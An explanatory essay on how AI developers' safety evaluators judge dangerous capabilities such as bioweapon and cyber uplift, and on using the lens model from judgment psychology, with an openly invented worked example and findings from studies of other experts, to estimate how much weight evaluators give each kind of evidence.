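# Which Evidence Safety Evaluators Weight When They Judge Dangerous AI Capabilities

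## Who judges dangerous capabilities, and on what evidence

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help people build weapons, break into computer systems or automate AI research. The companies that train the most capable models do most of this testing themselves, before release. They publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its abilities, safeguards and behaviour under test. The part that matters most for safety policy is the determination, a formal verdict on whether the model crosses a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in the company's safety policy, that triggers extra safeguards.

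Such policies are now standard among large developers. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has one that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

Deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability takes judgment. Evaluators have to reach a yes or no from test scores, ratings by hired biologists, reports from outside testers and the impressions of colleagues who have used the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded in February 2026 that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like."

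### Three judgments that look like one

News coverage of a model release tends to treat three judgments as one. The first is what the model can do. The second is how much risk that creates, given who might use the model, what else they would need, and which safeguards they would face. The third is whether the company should release it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, illustrates the difference between a model's ability and its risk. The two products are one model with one set of weights, so they have the same abilities. Their risks differ because Fable 5.1 has filters that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser ones. Anthropic therefore offered Fable to everyone but limited direct access to Mythos to vetted people and organizations.

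*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the gap between a model's abilities and the risk it poses. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height. Each would-be attacker arrives with part of a ladder already built from money, training, materials and access, and a model adds rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment might help a state that owns centrifuges, but it would leave an amateur in a basement roughly where they started. A high test score therefore does not settle the question of risk, which also depends on what the attacker already has.

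Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must separately present the evidence on what each model can do, estimate the risk left after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. In its risk estimate, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, distinguished marginal risk (what the company's systems add to the risk other developers already pose) from absolute risk (what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices). A company can truthfully report that its marginal risk is small while the absolute risk is large.

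The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also separates the capability threshold from the likelihood of severe harm with safeguards in place, and it requires the company to sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Because release can depend on competitors' actions, which are not evidence of what a model can do, the decision to release is a poor guide to what the evaluators believed.

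Anthropic does not always establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It notes that it may spend less time on the question where safeguards are already in place. It "conservatively" treats models as having crossed one of its biological thresholds, without being sure that they have. It decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of a higher biological threshold but tightened the safeguards anyway, so extra safeguards do not necessarily mean that a model has crossed a threshold.

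### The thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence now holds back work on such weapons.

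The footnotes to the Anthropic policy make CB-2 more precise. The team it concerns might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, but it lacks experts of a kind who number in the hundreds worldwide. An evaluator has to imagine that team trying to take a chemical or biological agent from design to release, failing with only the best AI models of 2023 and succeeding with the new model.

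Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in either of two ways. The first is that the company's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is that AI progress is accelerating dramatically, which means at least two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power grows 3× and algorithms become 3× more efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 9×, so a doubled year would bring 9 × 9 = 81×. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress. The second condition is not met if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic added that clarification in July 2026 and admitted that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

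The scaling policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic sets its cyber tiers in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published under California's law on frontier AI. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with active operations that use known attack techniques, but still needs human input to complete large ones. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations by itself, develops new offensive methods and adapts to keep its foothold.

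Other developers use different names for their capability thresholds. OpenAI uses High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

Each of Anthropic's thresholds describes something that people, or a model, could accomplish in the world rather than a test score, so somebody has to decide what a given score implies about that. The company has moved further from fixed rules over time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy tied capability levels to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations, reasoning that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and began asking its staff to argue that a model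 was sufficiently far from the threshold. In its 2026 policy, the company says it cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will decide the matter. That seems a sensible response to tests that go out of date within months, but it also means that there is no published formula for getting from the evidence to a judgment.

### Who decides

Anthropic employees ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1. Hired specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence probed the model and rated what they obtained from it. Outside organizations supplied tests or ran them: SecureBio on virology, Dyno Therapeutics on the design of biological sequences, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on AI research. Anthropic says their input contributes to its determinations and launch decisions, but they do not make the determinations. METR noted that it had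 not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

The sign-off procedure in the Anthropic policy applies to Risk Reports. In-house experts draft the report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, then receive the decision. Their explicit approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. The policy sets out no equivalent procedure for the threshold verdict in a single system card, except that the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions. The evaluator is therefore a group of unstated size.

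External review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the AI research threshold and the public version has significant redactions. The Trust can also request a review. The compulsory case is somewhat circular, because the outside check on the most consequential verdict starts only after Anthropic has reached that verdict itself.

OpenAI gives the central role to its Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and may recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise makes internal governance bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council, responsible for responding to worrying results. At all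 three companies, outsiders mostly supply information for decisions that insiders make.

### The kinds of evidence

In the psychology of judgment, a piece of evidence available to the judge is a cue. Evaluators of AI models have seven main kinds.

- Automated evaluations are fixed sets of tasks, scored without a fresh human judgment of each answer. Anthropic often names a score that would count as notable. On one virology test that score is the average of human experts.
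- In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model and rate what they obtain. Anthropic's scale for usefulness runs from 0, nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.
- Uplift trials compare people who have a model's help with people who do not, on the same task. The difference in performance is the uplift. These trials take a lot of effort, and Anthropic may skip them for models that do not push the frontier.
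- Staff surveys ask employees how much more productive a model makes them.
- Impressions from internal use are what researchers notice when they work with a model day to day, including the cases where it did worse than a competent colleague would have.
- Capability trend lines condense many benchmarks into one number per model, then show whether the newest model sits above the line through its predecessors.
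- Misuse records document what real users have attempted with models already on the market. For a model awaiting release they can describe only its predecessors.

METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own. When METR and Anthropic agree, this is partly because they looked at the same evidence.

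### Why a list of reasons does not reveal the weights

System cards give many reasons for their verdicts. Anthropic calls its own staff's experience with Mythos 5.1 "the most significant factor" in judging that the model cannot replace its researchers. On biological weapons, it describes automated evaluations as necessary but not sufficient. These are stated weights, meaning how important judges say a cue was. A stated weight is different from a cue weight, which is how much the verdict would change if that cue changed and the others stayed the same.

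Only cases where the types of evidence disagree can show which ones evaluators rely on. Suppose a company releases five models in a row, and each scores higher on benchmarks, impresses red teamers more and gets better staff reviews than the last. Each system card cites all three as reasons. The cards would read the same whether the evaluators balanced all three or followed the staff reviews regardless of the benchmarks. A model with excellent benchmark scores that experts found useless would help distinguish these possibilities.

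A test can also stop influencing verdicts while remaining on the public list of evidence. Once every new model passes a test, it can't distinguish one model from the next, and evaluators call it saturated. Anthropic stopped running its older automated AI research tasks because recent models had beaten the best human baselines, and it explained this openly. Some evidence that influences a verdict may never appear on the public list. Anthropic redacts many of its internal measures of research speed, and METR drew on one source that it could not disclose.

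MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, concluded that most of the CB-2 determination depends on weaknesses that red teaming exposed: poor strategic judgment, a lack of expert-level ideas and badly calibrated technical guidance. This is a reasonable inference from the document, but it relies on the stated reasons for one model. It cannot show what Anthropic would have decided if the red teamers had been impressed and the automated scores had been poor.

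Finding out how much weight evaluators actually give each kind of evidence takes many judgments on cases where the evidence varies. Psychologists have a method for this, the lens model, which also addresses an easily overlooked question: whether the evidence that sways evaluators also predicts harm. It may not, since a panel might rely heavily on a vivid cue that predicts almost nothing, or ignore a dull one that does predict harm.

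Nobody appears to have published a lens-model study of AI safety evaluators, so no one can quantify how much an Anthropic or OpenAI panel relies on red teaming, and any claim about such weights has to rest on indirect evidence. Studies of other experts show how people usually combine cues, but doctors and weather forecasters learn how their cases turned out far more often than people judging the risk of a pandemic weapon. Written determinations show the weights evaluators say they used. Experiments on how models are tested and rated can show that a cue or a rating changes, but not that the verdict changes with it. For harm, controlled trials and misuse records offer surrogate criteria, which are measurable stand-ins for catastrophes too rare or too severe to observe. A trial in which novices write better laboratory plans is evidence about one step toward a weapon, and evaluators must judge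 how much it reveals about the remaining steps.

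## The lens model and its equation, with a worked example

An evaluator cannot see whether a model will one day help someone build a weapon, just as a doctor cannot see how long a patient will live. Both have to infer the answer from the evidence they have. The lens model is a way to diagram and measure such inferences. The criterion, which is the outcome the judge wants to know, is on the left, and the judgment is on the right. The cues, or pieces of evidence, sit between them like a lens through which the judge looks at the criterion. A line connects each cue to each side. The left-hand line represents cue validity, which is how strongly the cue is related to the criterion, and the right-hand line represents how much the judge relies on the cue.

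A cue's two lines can differ in strength. People who try to tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text often take first-person pronouns as a sign of a human author. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of language models as judges, notes that this cue is plausible but invalid. Its line to the judgment is strong, but its line to the text's actual author is very weak.

### From perception to the clinic

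Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, developed the lens model to explain perception, such as how people judge an object's size or distance from imperfect visual cues. The lens analogy came from his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) write in *Brunswik’s Lens Model* that crediting Brunswik alone is somewhat misleading, although Brunswik was the one who cared about experiments and numbers.

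Brunswik saw two sources of error in judgment. The judge may be imperfect, or the cues may be unreliable evidence about the world. He thought the unreliable cues were the more basic problem. A psychologist who studies only the judge will blame the judge for mistakes nobody could have avoided.

In 1955, Kenneth Hammond applied the idea, which came from perception research, to clinical judgment. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. The study had many cases per judge, the same cues for every case, and a test score to check each estimate against, each of which would be hard to get in a study of AI evaluators.

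Hammond, Hursch, Tucker and others then developed the mathematics in a series of papers in 1964. They showed how to split a judge's accuracy into parts, some of which depend on the judge and some on the world.

### Two regressions on the same cues

A regression finds the weights that bring a sum of cues as close as possible to some outcome. The lens model uses two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the criterion and one to predict the judge. With three cues, X₁, X₂ and X₃, they look like this:

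criterion = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + error

judgment = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w₃X₃ + error

The b's describe how the world works. The w's are the judge's cue weights, which the researcher recovers from the judgments without asking the judge for them. The lens model equation, in the form that Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) give in *Determinants of linear judgment*, then connects the two:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

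- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the criterion, meaning how well the best weighted sum of these cues tracks it. No judge can change this number.
- Rₛ is consistency, meaning how well a fixed weighted sum reproduces the judge's verdicts. A judge who applied the same sum every time would score 1.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It depends on the pattern of the weights. Doubling all of the judge's weights would leave it unchanged.
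- C is the correlation between the two error terms. It is positive when the judge picks up something real that the weighted sums miss, such as a cue the researcher never listed.

The two square roots measure how much of the criterion and of the judgment the cues leave unexplained. If C is zero, the term containing them drops out, and achievement is the product of matching, predictability and consistency. A low value of any one of these keeps achievement low, even if the other two are high.

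The name "consistency" is slightly misleading, because a judge may score low on it either by being erratic or by steadily following a rule that is not a weighted sum of the listed cues. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases using the regression.

### An invented panel

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a panel rates the danger of many AI models on a continuous scale. It has three cues for each model: the model's score on a biology benchmark, the effect found in an uplift trial, and how easily the public can access the model. Suppose someone later measured the harm each model did.

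To keep the arithmetic simple, every quantity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the three cues are uncorrelated. Each weight then equals the correlation between its cue and the outcome.

| Cue | Weight for harm | Panel's weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Uplift-trial effect | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Ease of access | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Sum | | | 0.29 |

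Predictability, Rₑ, is the square root of the sum of the squared harm weights. The squares are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, which add up to 0.49, so Rₑ is 0.70. Even the judgments of an ideal user of these cues would have a correlation of only 0.70 with harm. The cues account for 49% of the variation in harm, and the other 51% comes from factors outside the cues, such as who happened to want a weapon and whether their equipment worked.

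Applying the same steps to the panel's weights gives its consistency. Their squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, so Rₛ is 0.73. A fixed formula accounts for 54% of the variation in the panel's ratings. The rest might reflect who attended the meeting, or an impression that nobody wrote down.

Matching is the sum of the products in the table divided by the product of predictability and consistency, or 0.29 ÷ (0.70 × 0.73) = 0.56. With C set to zero, achievement is 0.56 × 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.29.

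So the panel had an informative trial, but its ratings correlated only weakly with harm. If it applied its existing weights with perfect consistency, Rₛ would rise to 1 and achievement to 0.56 × 0.70 = 0.39. Researchers do this by replacing the judge with a formula built from the judge's own weights, a method called bootstrapping. If the panel stayed equally inconsistent but shifted its weights into the right proportions, G would rise to 1 and achievement to 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.51. Doing both would raise achievement to its maximum of 0.70.

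This panel's main problem is its weights, but the achievement score alone would not show that. Another invented panel, with matching of 0.95 and consistency of 0.44, also has an achievement of 0.29 (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.44). Perfect consistency would raise its achievement to 0.67, while perfect matching would raise it only to 0.31. The equation is useful because it can distinguish a panel that should give benchmarks less weight from one that needs a checklist to make its judgments more consistent.

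The value of C matters for the checklist. Suppose the original panel includes a biologist with a good sense of whether a model's advice would work in a real laboratory, and this raises C from 0 to 0.2. The second part of the equation then adds 0.2 × √0.51 × √0.46, or about 0.10, and achievement rises from 0.29 to 0.39, the same as the panel's own formula would achieve without the biologist. If C were higher than about 0.22, replacing the panel with its formula would make the ratings worse.

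Achievement also doesn't show whether a panel's ratings are too low across the board, which matters a great deal for safety. It is a correlation, so it measures only how well the panel puts models in the right order. If a panel halved all its danger ratings, its achievement would stay the same, but it might clear every model. The equation also treats errors in either direction as equally bad, as Karelaia and Hogarth point out, but few people would think an unnecessary safeguard is as bad as a missed weapon.

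### Too few models, and cues that rise together

Judges in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected made 88 judgments each on average, and the middle half of the studies had between 25 and 91 per judge. A company that issued ten determinations a year would need almost nine years to reach the average. By then the tests, staff and thresholds would have changed, and the weights probably would have too.

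Determinations are also yes-or-no verdicts rather than ratings on a scale. Logistic regression, a version of the method for outcomes with two values, can handle such verdicts. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) used it to recover the weights behind 1,000 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and compared them with the weights of ten language models judging the same cases. But its sample contained 500 violations and 500 non-violations. If a panel has found every model so far to be below a threshold, its verdicts do not vary, and regression cannot estimate the weights behind them.

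Correlated cues are a subtler problem. AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) the figure was 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks. (The G in that title stands for general ability, not matching.) *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites earlier research that found an average correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, across 591 models and twelve tests.

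If the invented panel keeps the same weights but the benchmark score and the trial effect correlate at 0.9, matching rises from 0.56 to 0.94 and achievement from 0.29 to 0.70. The panel still relies on the benchmark, and does better because the benchmark now carries most of the trial's information. But if a developer trains a model in a way that raises its benchmark scores without making it more useful to novices, the correlation breaks and the panel's bad weights make its judgments less accurate.

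Correlated cues also make the weights hard to recover. A second panel might have the opposite preferences, giving 0.7 to the trial and 0.2 to the benchmark. If the cues are uncorrelated, predictions from the two panels' formulas correlate at 0.54, so a researcher could tell the panels apart. If the two cues correlate at 0.9, the predictions correlate at 0.97. Other things being equal, the margin of error on each of these two weights more than doubles, and a study would need about five times as many cases to regain its precision.

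Some models have unusual score profiles, which would help to separate the weights. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions an analysis that found a second dimension behind benchmark scores, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that code well but are poor at vision and mathematics. All these figures come from automated tests. Expert ratings and trial results may correlate less strongly with benchmarks than benchmarks do with each other, which would make the weights easier to separate.

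Researchers can also invent cases in which the cues vary independently. Brunswik would have objected, because he argued for representative design, which means studying judges on cases whose cues vary and correlate as they do in the judge's real surroundings. An evaluator who reads about a model that has superb benchmark scores but gives useless advice may suspect a broken test and judge the case differently from an ordinary one. The weights estimated from invented cases may therefore not apply to real ones. Natural cases avoid this problem, but their cues are correlated, which makes it hard to estimate the weight of each cue separately.

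### Rules with cut-offs

The regressions assume that the judge adds up the cues, but safety evaluators may not. Suppose a panel raises the alarm only if a model beats the expert average on a virology test and red teamers also give it at least 3 out of 4 for usefulness. The red teamers' rating then decides the verdict if the model passes the virology test, and has no effect otherwise. A regression over many such cases would give the rating a middling weight, which is wrong for every one of them. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that when a rule does not simply add cues, the importance of a single cue may be impossible to assess.

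The same kind of error can bias the matching index, G. In *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy*, Leipold, Bröder and Schnuerch (2025) ran simulations in which the regression omitted a cue, ignored an interaction between cues or assumed a straight line where the true relationship was curved. The usual procedure, which fits a separate regression for each judge, could then produce severely biased values of G. Their proposed hierarchical model, which analyses the judges jointly, gave markedly more accurate results, but it needs data from several judges. A company panel that publishes one joint verdict counts as a single judge unless its members' individual ratings were kept.

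### When the catastrophe has not happened

The left side of the lens poses the hardest problem because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to correlate with evaluators' verdicts. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies without criterion data from their analysis, so they would have excluded a study of AI evaluators that lacked such data.

Half of the method can still be used without outcomes. Judgment analysis, which recovers a judge's weights from many judgments, uses only the right side of the lens. It could show that a panel follows benchmarks, but whether the panel *should* follow them depends on cue validity, which must be estimated with a surrogate criterion.

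Researchers in other fields have also had to use substitutes for an objective criterion. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) reviewed 31 studies in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* and marked those with a subjective criterion. In one, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and the criterion was a single physician's opinion. In another, the researchers compared 40 general practitioners' antidepressant prescriptions with those of a guideline expert. A study of pathologists who judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease instead used an objective criterion, the number of months each patient survived.

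If the criterion is somebody else's judgment, achievement measures agreement with that judgment. Weller and Barkett used historical German credit ratings as their criterion. The weights behind those ratings included 0.16 for sex and marital status, the same as for housing, and 0.13 for being a foreign worker. A language model that matched the ratings perfectly would have reproduced any discrimination in them. Scoring one AI panel against another's verdicts would have a similar flaw, since any error both panels made would count as accuracy.

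Uplift trials and records of misuse look like better surrogates because they involve people actually doing things, but the gap between them and a catastrophe matters more than one might expect. Suppose a panel's ratings correlate at 0.8 with the results of a trial, and the trial results correlate at 0.5 with real harm. The correlation between the panel's ratings and harm could then be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92, so we can't assume it is 0.4, the product of the two. The range is this wide because the panel may be tracking either the part of the trial result that is related to harm or the part that isn't.

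In Laubrock's experiment with language models, a rule that worked on one standard failed on another. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training made it better at telling AI-written from human-written newspaper articles. The same training pushed its accuracy on chat messages below chance, because features that mark AI authorship in news suggest human authorship in chats. An evaluation panel that tuned its weights on a convenient trial could make a similar error. If the trial graded laboratory plans but the real obstacle for attackers was manual skill, the panel would have learned to weight the wrong evidence.

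Circularity is a separate danger, and it arises easily because good evidence is scarce. Suppose a panel reads the results of a company's only uplift trial before reaching its verdict, and a researcher later uses the same results as the criterion. In the worked example, the harm weights would become 0 for the benchmark, 1 for the trial and 0 for access. Predictability would rise to 1.00, but only because the trial predicts itself. The panel's achievement would be 0.20, the weight it gives to the trial, while a panel that copied the trial result would score 1.00. Achievement would then measure how much the panel trusts trials rather than how accurate it is.

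A second trial helps only if it is independent of the first. Two trials with the same tasks, graders and scoring scheme share the same quirks, which will inflate the apparent validity of the trial that serves as a cue. It is cleaner to record the panel's verdict first and then compare it with a trial the panel has not seen, one that uses different participants and preferably tests a later step on the way to harm.

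### Alternatives to adding everything up

Some psychologists doubt that people weigh and sum cues. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed fast-and-frugal rules instead, the best known of which is take-the-best. To decide which of two AI models is more dangerous, an evaluator using this rule would look first at the cue they consider most valid, and move on to the next cue only if the first didn't favour either model. Take-the-best describes the order in which people look at evidence and when they stop looking, both of which a regression leaves out.

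The two accounts can be hard to tell apart from verdicts alone. Karelaia and Hogarth call a set of weights non-compensatory when each weight is larger than all the smaller ones put together. The invented panel's weights qualify, since 0.7 exceeds 0.2 + 0.1, and 0.2 exceeds 0.1. If each cue were simply present or absent, a panel that added up these weights and a panel that used take-the-best would choose the same model every time, because the other cues together cannot outweigh the benchmark when it favours one model. A regression that fits well therefore doesn't prove that evaluators considered all the evidence. Graded cues can distinguish the two accounts, for example when one model is slightly behind on the benchmark but far ahead in the trial.

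The evidence suggests that take-the-best describes a special case. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) cites experiments by Arndt Bröder in which the share of participants using take-the-best exceeded half only when looking at a cue had a cost, the cues appeared one after another, and participants received feedback. In the other conditions, most people weighted and summed the cues. Trials are expensive for AI evaluators, so they might sometimes stop early too.

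Scholten and colleagues object to both approaches because neither describes how people learn. The regression version estimates one set of weights for all of a judge's cases, and take-the-best assumes that the judge already knows which cues are valid. Their diffusion lens model treats each decision as a gradual, noisy build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches one of two boundaries, such as "truth" or "lie". The average speed of the build-up is

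speed = base speed + sensitivity × validity of the cues shown

and sensitivity can change from one decision to the next. A judge who knows nothing starts with a sensitivity near zero and guesses. As the judge learns which cues to trust, sensitivity rises and decisions become faster and more accurate. The model also adds some time for taking in each cue.

They fitted the model to two earlier experiments, with 98 and 160 participants. Each participant made 246 predictions per session, such as whether a witness was lying. For each prediction, they saw one to three faces on a screen, and afterward they learned whether they were right. Sensitivity to cue validity rose with practice, as the theory predicts, and each extra face added about 150 milliseconds to the time a prediction took. The model overestimated people's accuracy when two strong cues pointed in opposite directions and the prediction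 depended on a weak third cue. This weakness matters for safety evaluation, where conflicting strong evidence is what makes a case hard.

An evaluation panel could not supply the data this model needs. It deliberates for days or weeks, so its response times mean little, and it almost never finds out whether it was right. But the objection to fixed weights still applies to panels. Anthropic, for instance, stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in 2024. If a panel followed benchmarks before such a change and red teamers afterwards, a single regression across both periods would give moderate weights for both and poor consistency, when the panel may have been perfectly consistent in each period. Fitting the two periods separately would fix that, but each fit would have only half of an already small number of cases.

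## What lens-model studies of other experts found

A bank eventually learns whether a borrower went bankrupt, and a forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. In fields like these, researchers can compare experts' judgments with the outcomes, the two sides of the lens, and measure how accurate the experts were. Kaufmann and colleagues combined 31 such studies, with 49 judgment tasks and 1,055 participants. They excluded studies that told judges during the task how well they were doing, reasoning that managers and doctors seldom get such feedback. AI evaluators seldom get it either, so this collection is more relevant to them than the larger one by Karelaia and Hogarth, where 186 of the 259 tasks gave people a chance to learn.

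### How accurate the experts were

Average achievement across the 49 tasks was 0.39. That is probably too low, because noise in the judgments or in the outcome measures weakens the correlation between them. After correcting for noise, Kaufmann and colleagues put the average at 0.45. The correction is partly guesswork, because they had no reliability figures for judges in education and psychology and assumed a value of 0.90. With or without the correction, the judgments account for only 15% to 20% of the variation in outcomes.

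The average also hides enormous differences between jobs.

| Judges | What they predicted | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weather forecasters (2 of them students) | Maximum temperature over 24 hours | 0.96 |
| 13 executives, managers and sales staff | Advertising sales at *Time* magazine | 0.75 |
| 43 bank loan officers | Bankruptcy of large companies | 0.51 |
| 7 meteorologists | Hail | 0.43 |
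| 5 social workers | Violence by psychiatric patients within a week of admission | 0.18 |
| 30 psychologists and psychiatrists | Violence by psychiatric patients within a week of admission | 0.12 |
| 38 security analysts | Returns on securities | 0.12 |
| 3 pathologists | Survival with Hodgkin's disease | 0.00 |
| 18 prison psychologists and case managers | Violence in the first six months of a sentence | −0.01 |

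Low scores can have different causes. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the returns on those securities from the financial profiles the analysts saw. The professionals who predicted violence and a group who read lie-detector charts seem to have scored low for a different reason. Across their four tasks, predictability averaged 0.80 and consistency 0.85, but matching averaged only 0.17. Apparently the files held good evidence, and the professionals used it consistently but gave weight to the wrong parts of it. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that psychologists may need to learn more about which cues matter.

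That may be too harsh, because the prison study had 17 cues and only 33 inmates. A regression with that many cues would account for about 17/32, or 53%, of the variation in violence even if all 17 cues were random numbers, which alone would give a predictability of 0.73. Unless the original researchers corrected for this, much of the apparent predictability could be due to chance in the sample, and no judge can match weights that arise by chance. A study of an AI panel that used a dozen tests as cues for thirty models would have the same problem.

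### Whether expertise helps

Karelaia and Hogarth found an average achievement of 0.55, compared with 0.39 in the other collection. Most of the gap seems to come from learning, since achievement averaged 0.60 in tasks that let people learn and 0.44 in tasks that did not. The learning tasks were also more predictable, but the difference remained after accounting for predictability.

Practice raised achievement by 0.18, from a starting level of 0.41, over an average of 103 cases. Telling people how the cues relate to the outcome helped, but telling them the right answer after each case had no detectable benefit. So AI evaluators might learn little from a list of which models had caused harm, even if they eventually got one.

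Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) found that experts did no better than novices. Experts' achievement averaged 0.49 against novices' 0.56, a difference that was not statistically significant, and their matching was clearly lower, at 0.68 against 0.83. But the experts' tasks were also less predictable. After adjusting for such differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found no gap in matching, and the experts were more consistent. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the 2008 journal version, which covers 249 tasks, as showing that expertise goes with *lower* achievement, but the 2007 version supports only the weaker claim that expertise makes no clear difference.

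In their own data, Kaufmann and colleagues put experts at 0.37 and students at 0.40, or 0.47 and 0.46 after correction. I wouldn't read much into either comparison, because only the weather study gave experts and students the same tasks. Otherwise, the averages compare groups doing different tasks, such as loan officers judging bankruptcies and students guessing marathon times.

Experts did stand out on one measure, the C term, which captures anything real that a judge picks up outside the listed cues. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. At the experts' average predictability and consistency, a C of 0.17 adds roughly 0.06 to achievement. This is small, but it suggests that a specialist's unexplained hunch sometimes contains information.

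### Replacing the judge with a formula

Bootstrapping replaces a judge with a formula built from the judge's own weights. The formula applies these weights consistently but misses anything the judge noticed outside the cues. The net gain is the formula's accuracy (G × Rₑ) minus the judge's achievement.

A bootstrapped formula differs from what psychologists call a proper linear model, which is built on outcomes. Bishop and Trout's favourite example of a proper model predicts the quality of a red Bordeaux from the age of the vintage and three facts about the climate, with weights fitted to the market price of mature wines. AI evaluators have no comparable outcomes to fit weights to, so bootstrapping is the only one of the two methods they can use at present.

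Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, compared judges with their own formulas in 52 tasks from 35 studies. The formulas did better by an average of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). They count 42 tasks in which the formula did better, but that seems to include ties, since their results table lists 35 gains, 6 zeros and 11 losses.

The average gain was 0.03 for experts (interval −0.07 to 0.10) and 0.12 for novices. Karelaia and Hogarth found similar gains of 0.01 for experts and 0.11 for novices, although the two collections share many studies.

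Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a much larger gain of 0.23 after correcting for measurement error, and in that analysis experts benefit more than novices. The comparison looks uneven, because 0.23 is the difference between the formulas' corrected score (0.62) and the judges' uncorrected score (0.39). Against the judges' corrected score of 0.45, the gain would be 0.17. A formula in real use would also have to work with noisy measurements.

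Replacing an AI panel with a formula made from its past verdicts might help even less than these averages suggest. Karelaia and Hogarth found that this method, called bootstrapping, helped most when judges did not have to gather the cues themselves and when the cues overlapped little. AI evaluators gather much of their own evidence, and their test scores overlap heavily. A very inconsistent panel would still benefit, but nobody knows how consistent the panels are.

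### How nurses weighed the signs of danger

Hospital nurses make a judgement that resembles a dangerous-capability assessment when they look at a few readings and decide whether to raise the alarm. Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, studied 34 experienced nurses and 63 nursing students in the north of England.

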